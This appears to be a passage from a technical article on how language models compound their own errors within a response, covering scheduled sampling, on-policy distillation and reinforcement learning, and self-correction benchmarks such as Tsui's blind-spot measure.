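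| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Difference (points) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3 4B | 39% | 60% | 21 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29% | 50% | 21 | 1.71 |

From 1.7B upwards, the relative risk rises mainly because the larger models make fewer false claims after true ones, while the difference in percentage points barely changes. For the smallest model, the relative risk could not have exceeded 1.35, because 74% of its claims after a true one were already false and that rate cannot exceed 100% after a false one.

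Shared difficulty could produce figures like these. Suppose that claims in half of the responses are false 15% of the time and in the other half 60% of the time, and that no claim affects any other. A false claim is then more likely to come from a difficult topic. The next claim would be false 51% of the time after a false one and 29% after a true one, almost exactly the figures for the 8B model. Restricting the analysis to mixed responses removes topics on which the model gets everything right or everything wrong, but leaves this kind of variation. (It also removes unbroken runs of false claims. With all responses included, the relative risk for the 8B model is 2.85.)

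The paper's headline claim that bigger models are less reliable is based on a different measure: the rise in the false-claim rate from the start to the end of a response, divided by the rate at the start. The next table converts this relative rise into approximate false-claim rates for LongFact++.

| Model | False at the start | Relative rise | False at the end | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
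| Qwen3 0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 38% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| Qwen3 14B | 19% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

The rate of false claims rises most for the 4B model in percentage points, and by far the most for the 32B model in relative terms. Even so, the 32B model makes fewer false claims than any of the five smaller models at both the start and the end of a response. Accuracy does appear to decline within a response, including in biographies, where the 32B model goes from about 14% false claims to about 45%. But a response may begin with the best-known facts and move on to obscure ones, which would raise the error rate even if earlier errors had no effect.

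Chakrabarti tried to establish a causal link by changing how tokens were drawn. While a model writes, a larger model from the same family also forecasts each token. At certain points, the program lowers the probability of tokens on which the two models disagree by an unusual amount. With the best setting for each of six models, this reduced the share of false claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74%. The procedure holds the average disagreement fixed to avoid passing on the larger model's answers. But it still uses the larger model's knowledge to choose tokens, so it could reduce errors unrelated to earlier ones.

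A narrower test changed only the tokens between two consecutive false claims and prevented the second false claim in 21% to 60% of cases. Chakrabarti had selected only cases where the second claim was false, so resampling that claim without changing the tokens before it would also have prevented some of them. In the 8B model's mixed responses, half of the claims that follow a false one are true. Changing the tokens prevented 33% to 39% of that model's second false claims, which is no better than resampling alone might do.

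Semantic entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that followed other false claims than for the first false claim in a run. This may be only because new responses seldom mention the later details.

### Scheduled sampling

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed scheduled sampling as a remedy for exposure bias. The method replaces a growing share of the true tokens with the model's own during training, so the contexts come to resemble those the model will meet when it generates text.

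Scheduled sampling, which trains a model partly on its own predicted tokens, worked well at first. On image captions, it raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6, and it helped its developers win a captioning competition. Replacing every token with the model's own predictions from the start of training reduced the score to 11.2. Replacing some tokens with random words gave 29.2, so part of the gain may have come from making the model less dependent on any single word.

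Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, then proved that the objective is improper, meaning that the true distribution over texts does not minimise it. His proof uses texts of two symbols. When the program replaces the first symbol, it keeps the original second symbol, so the network learns to predict a continuation from a different context.

In the two-writer example, suppose the program replaces half of the first letters with draws that are "a" 58% of the time. Among the contexts that show an "a", half contain a letter from the writer, and the next letter is then "a" with probability 0.845. The other half contain a replacement, which gives no information about the writer, so the next letter is "a" with probability 0.58. These contexts look identical to the network, so its best forecast is the average, 0.712. If the program replaces every first letter, the best forecast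 is 0.58 whatever the context shows. Either way, a network that already forecast the correct 0.845 would reduce its training loss by lowering that forecast.

Log loss is still strictly proper here, and 0.712 is the right forecast for the altered data, but that data pairs contexts with continuations that don't belong to them. When a program drew the previous letter at random, the right forecast of what the real writer wrote next is also 0.58, the forecast from intervening. Scheduled sampling trains the network to give less weight to drawn letters, but because it doesn't mark them, the network gives less weight to real letters too.

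Huszár suspected that the method had succeeded in practice because training stopped before it reached this optimum, or by coincidence.

### What distillation and reinforcement learning reward

Huszár also argued that pretraining has the wrong objective if the goal is realistic samples. If P is the distribution of real texts and Q is the model's, pretraining minimises the average of ln[P/Q] over real texts, which heavily penalises the model for giving a real text very little probability. Huszár preferred minimising the average of ln[Q/P] over the model's own texts, which penalises the model for writing text that nobody would write.

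Both quantities are lowest when Q equals P, but they have different minima when the model can't match P. Suppose real texts are "aa" half of the time and "bb" the other half, and a model must draw both letters independently with the same probability of "a". Minimizing the pretraining objective sets that probability to 0.5, so half of the model's texts are "ab" or "ba", which never occur in real texts. Minimizing the other objective sets it to 0 or 1, so the model writes only one of the two real texts.

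Huszár considered this second objective impractical because it requires the probability under P of any text the model might generate, which a collection of real texts doesn't provide. On-policy distillation instead uses a teacher model, which can assign a probability to any such text. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's, over the tokens the student draws, gives Huszár's preferred objective with the teacher in place of P. Other versions reverse the comparison at each position. Unlike scheduled sampling, both versions train the student on what should follow its actual context.

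Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own text, but scores the result. The table compares the methods in a hypothetical case where a response has begun with a wrong answer. In this case, writers in the training text retract such answers 5% of the time, the teacher retracts them 60% of the time, and a retraction always leads to the right answer.

| Method | Source of the context | What earns the best score | Best probability of a retraction |
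|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Real text | Matching what writers do next | 0.05 |
| Scheduled sampling | Real text with some tokens from the model | Matching the original text's next token | Below 0.05 |
| On-policy distillation | The student | Matching the teacher's forecast | 0.60 |
| Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards | The model | Ending with a correct answer | 1 |

The probability is lower for scheduled sampling because the writer of the original text had no reason to retract an answer that the program inserted later. On-policy distillation trains the student to imitate the teacher, so if the teacher defends its mistakes, the student will too. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to recover from errors that people rarely correct in writing, but only if those errors lower the reward. It also doesn't make the forecast honest, because a right-or-wrong reward pushes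 the model towards certainty.

### Self-correction in reasoning models

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) measured how often models correct an error in their own turn and how often they correct the same error in the user's message. In one example, the model explained that 1 + 1 equals 2 when the user's message said it equals 3, but ended its turn without a correction when the same error was placed at the start of its own answer.

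Tsui calculates the blind spot by dividing a model's accuracy after an error in its own turn by its accuracy after the same error in the user's message, then subtracting the result from 1. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that let a user write the beginning of the assistant's answer. The comparison also changes the position of the error, because the model continues its own sentence in the first case and starts a new reply in the second.

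Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 12% of the time without the word and 87% with it. With thinking mode on, it reached 84%. In written text, "Wait" often introduces a correction, so a correction is more likely to follow it. The models could evidently fix these errors, but without "Wait" they gave more probability to text that continued from the error without correcting it.

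The training data may explain the blind spot. In several common post-training datasets, the typical response contains no word such as "Wait" or "However" that might signal a correction. The typical response contains 30 such words in one large dataset from reasoning models and 170 in another. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, nearly all non-mathematical, and the model's blind spot shrank by 76%, even though most of the test problems were mathematical. This training used ordinary log loss on existing text, so a model can learn to correct itself without reinforcement learning if the text contains corrections. The result also suggests that learned consistency causes much of the blind spot.

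Reasoning models corrected errors in their own turn nearly as often as errors in the user's message, and sometimes more often. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved 92% of altered school mathematics problems when the error was in its own turn and 89% when it was in the user's message. But an 8-billion-parameter version fixed only 46% of the simplest errors when they were in its own turn, compared with 91% when they were in the user's message.

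These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence from 2026 is less direct. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* restates the earlier finding that thinking mode removes the effect of earlier errors. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) concludes from previous studies that asking a model to fix its own work in the same conversation is unreliable and sometimes turns right answers into wrong ones. It proposes reviewing the work in a separate session, so that the model reads it as someone else's.

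Presenting a model's real mistakes as someone else's may not help it correct most of them. When Tsui presented models' own errors as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known the right answers to the rest. GPT-4's 87% came from questions designed to produce false claims that were easy to check, and the prompt pointed to the exact claim in doubt.
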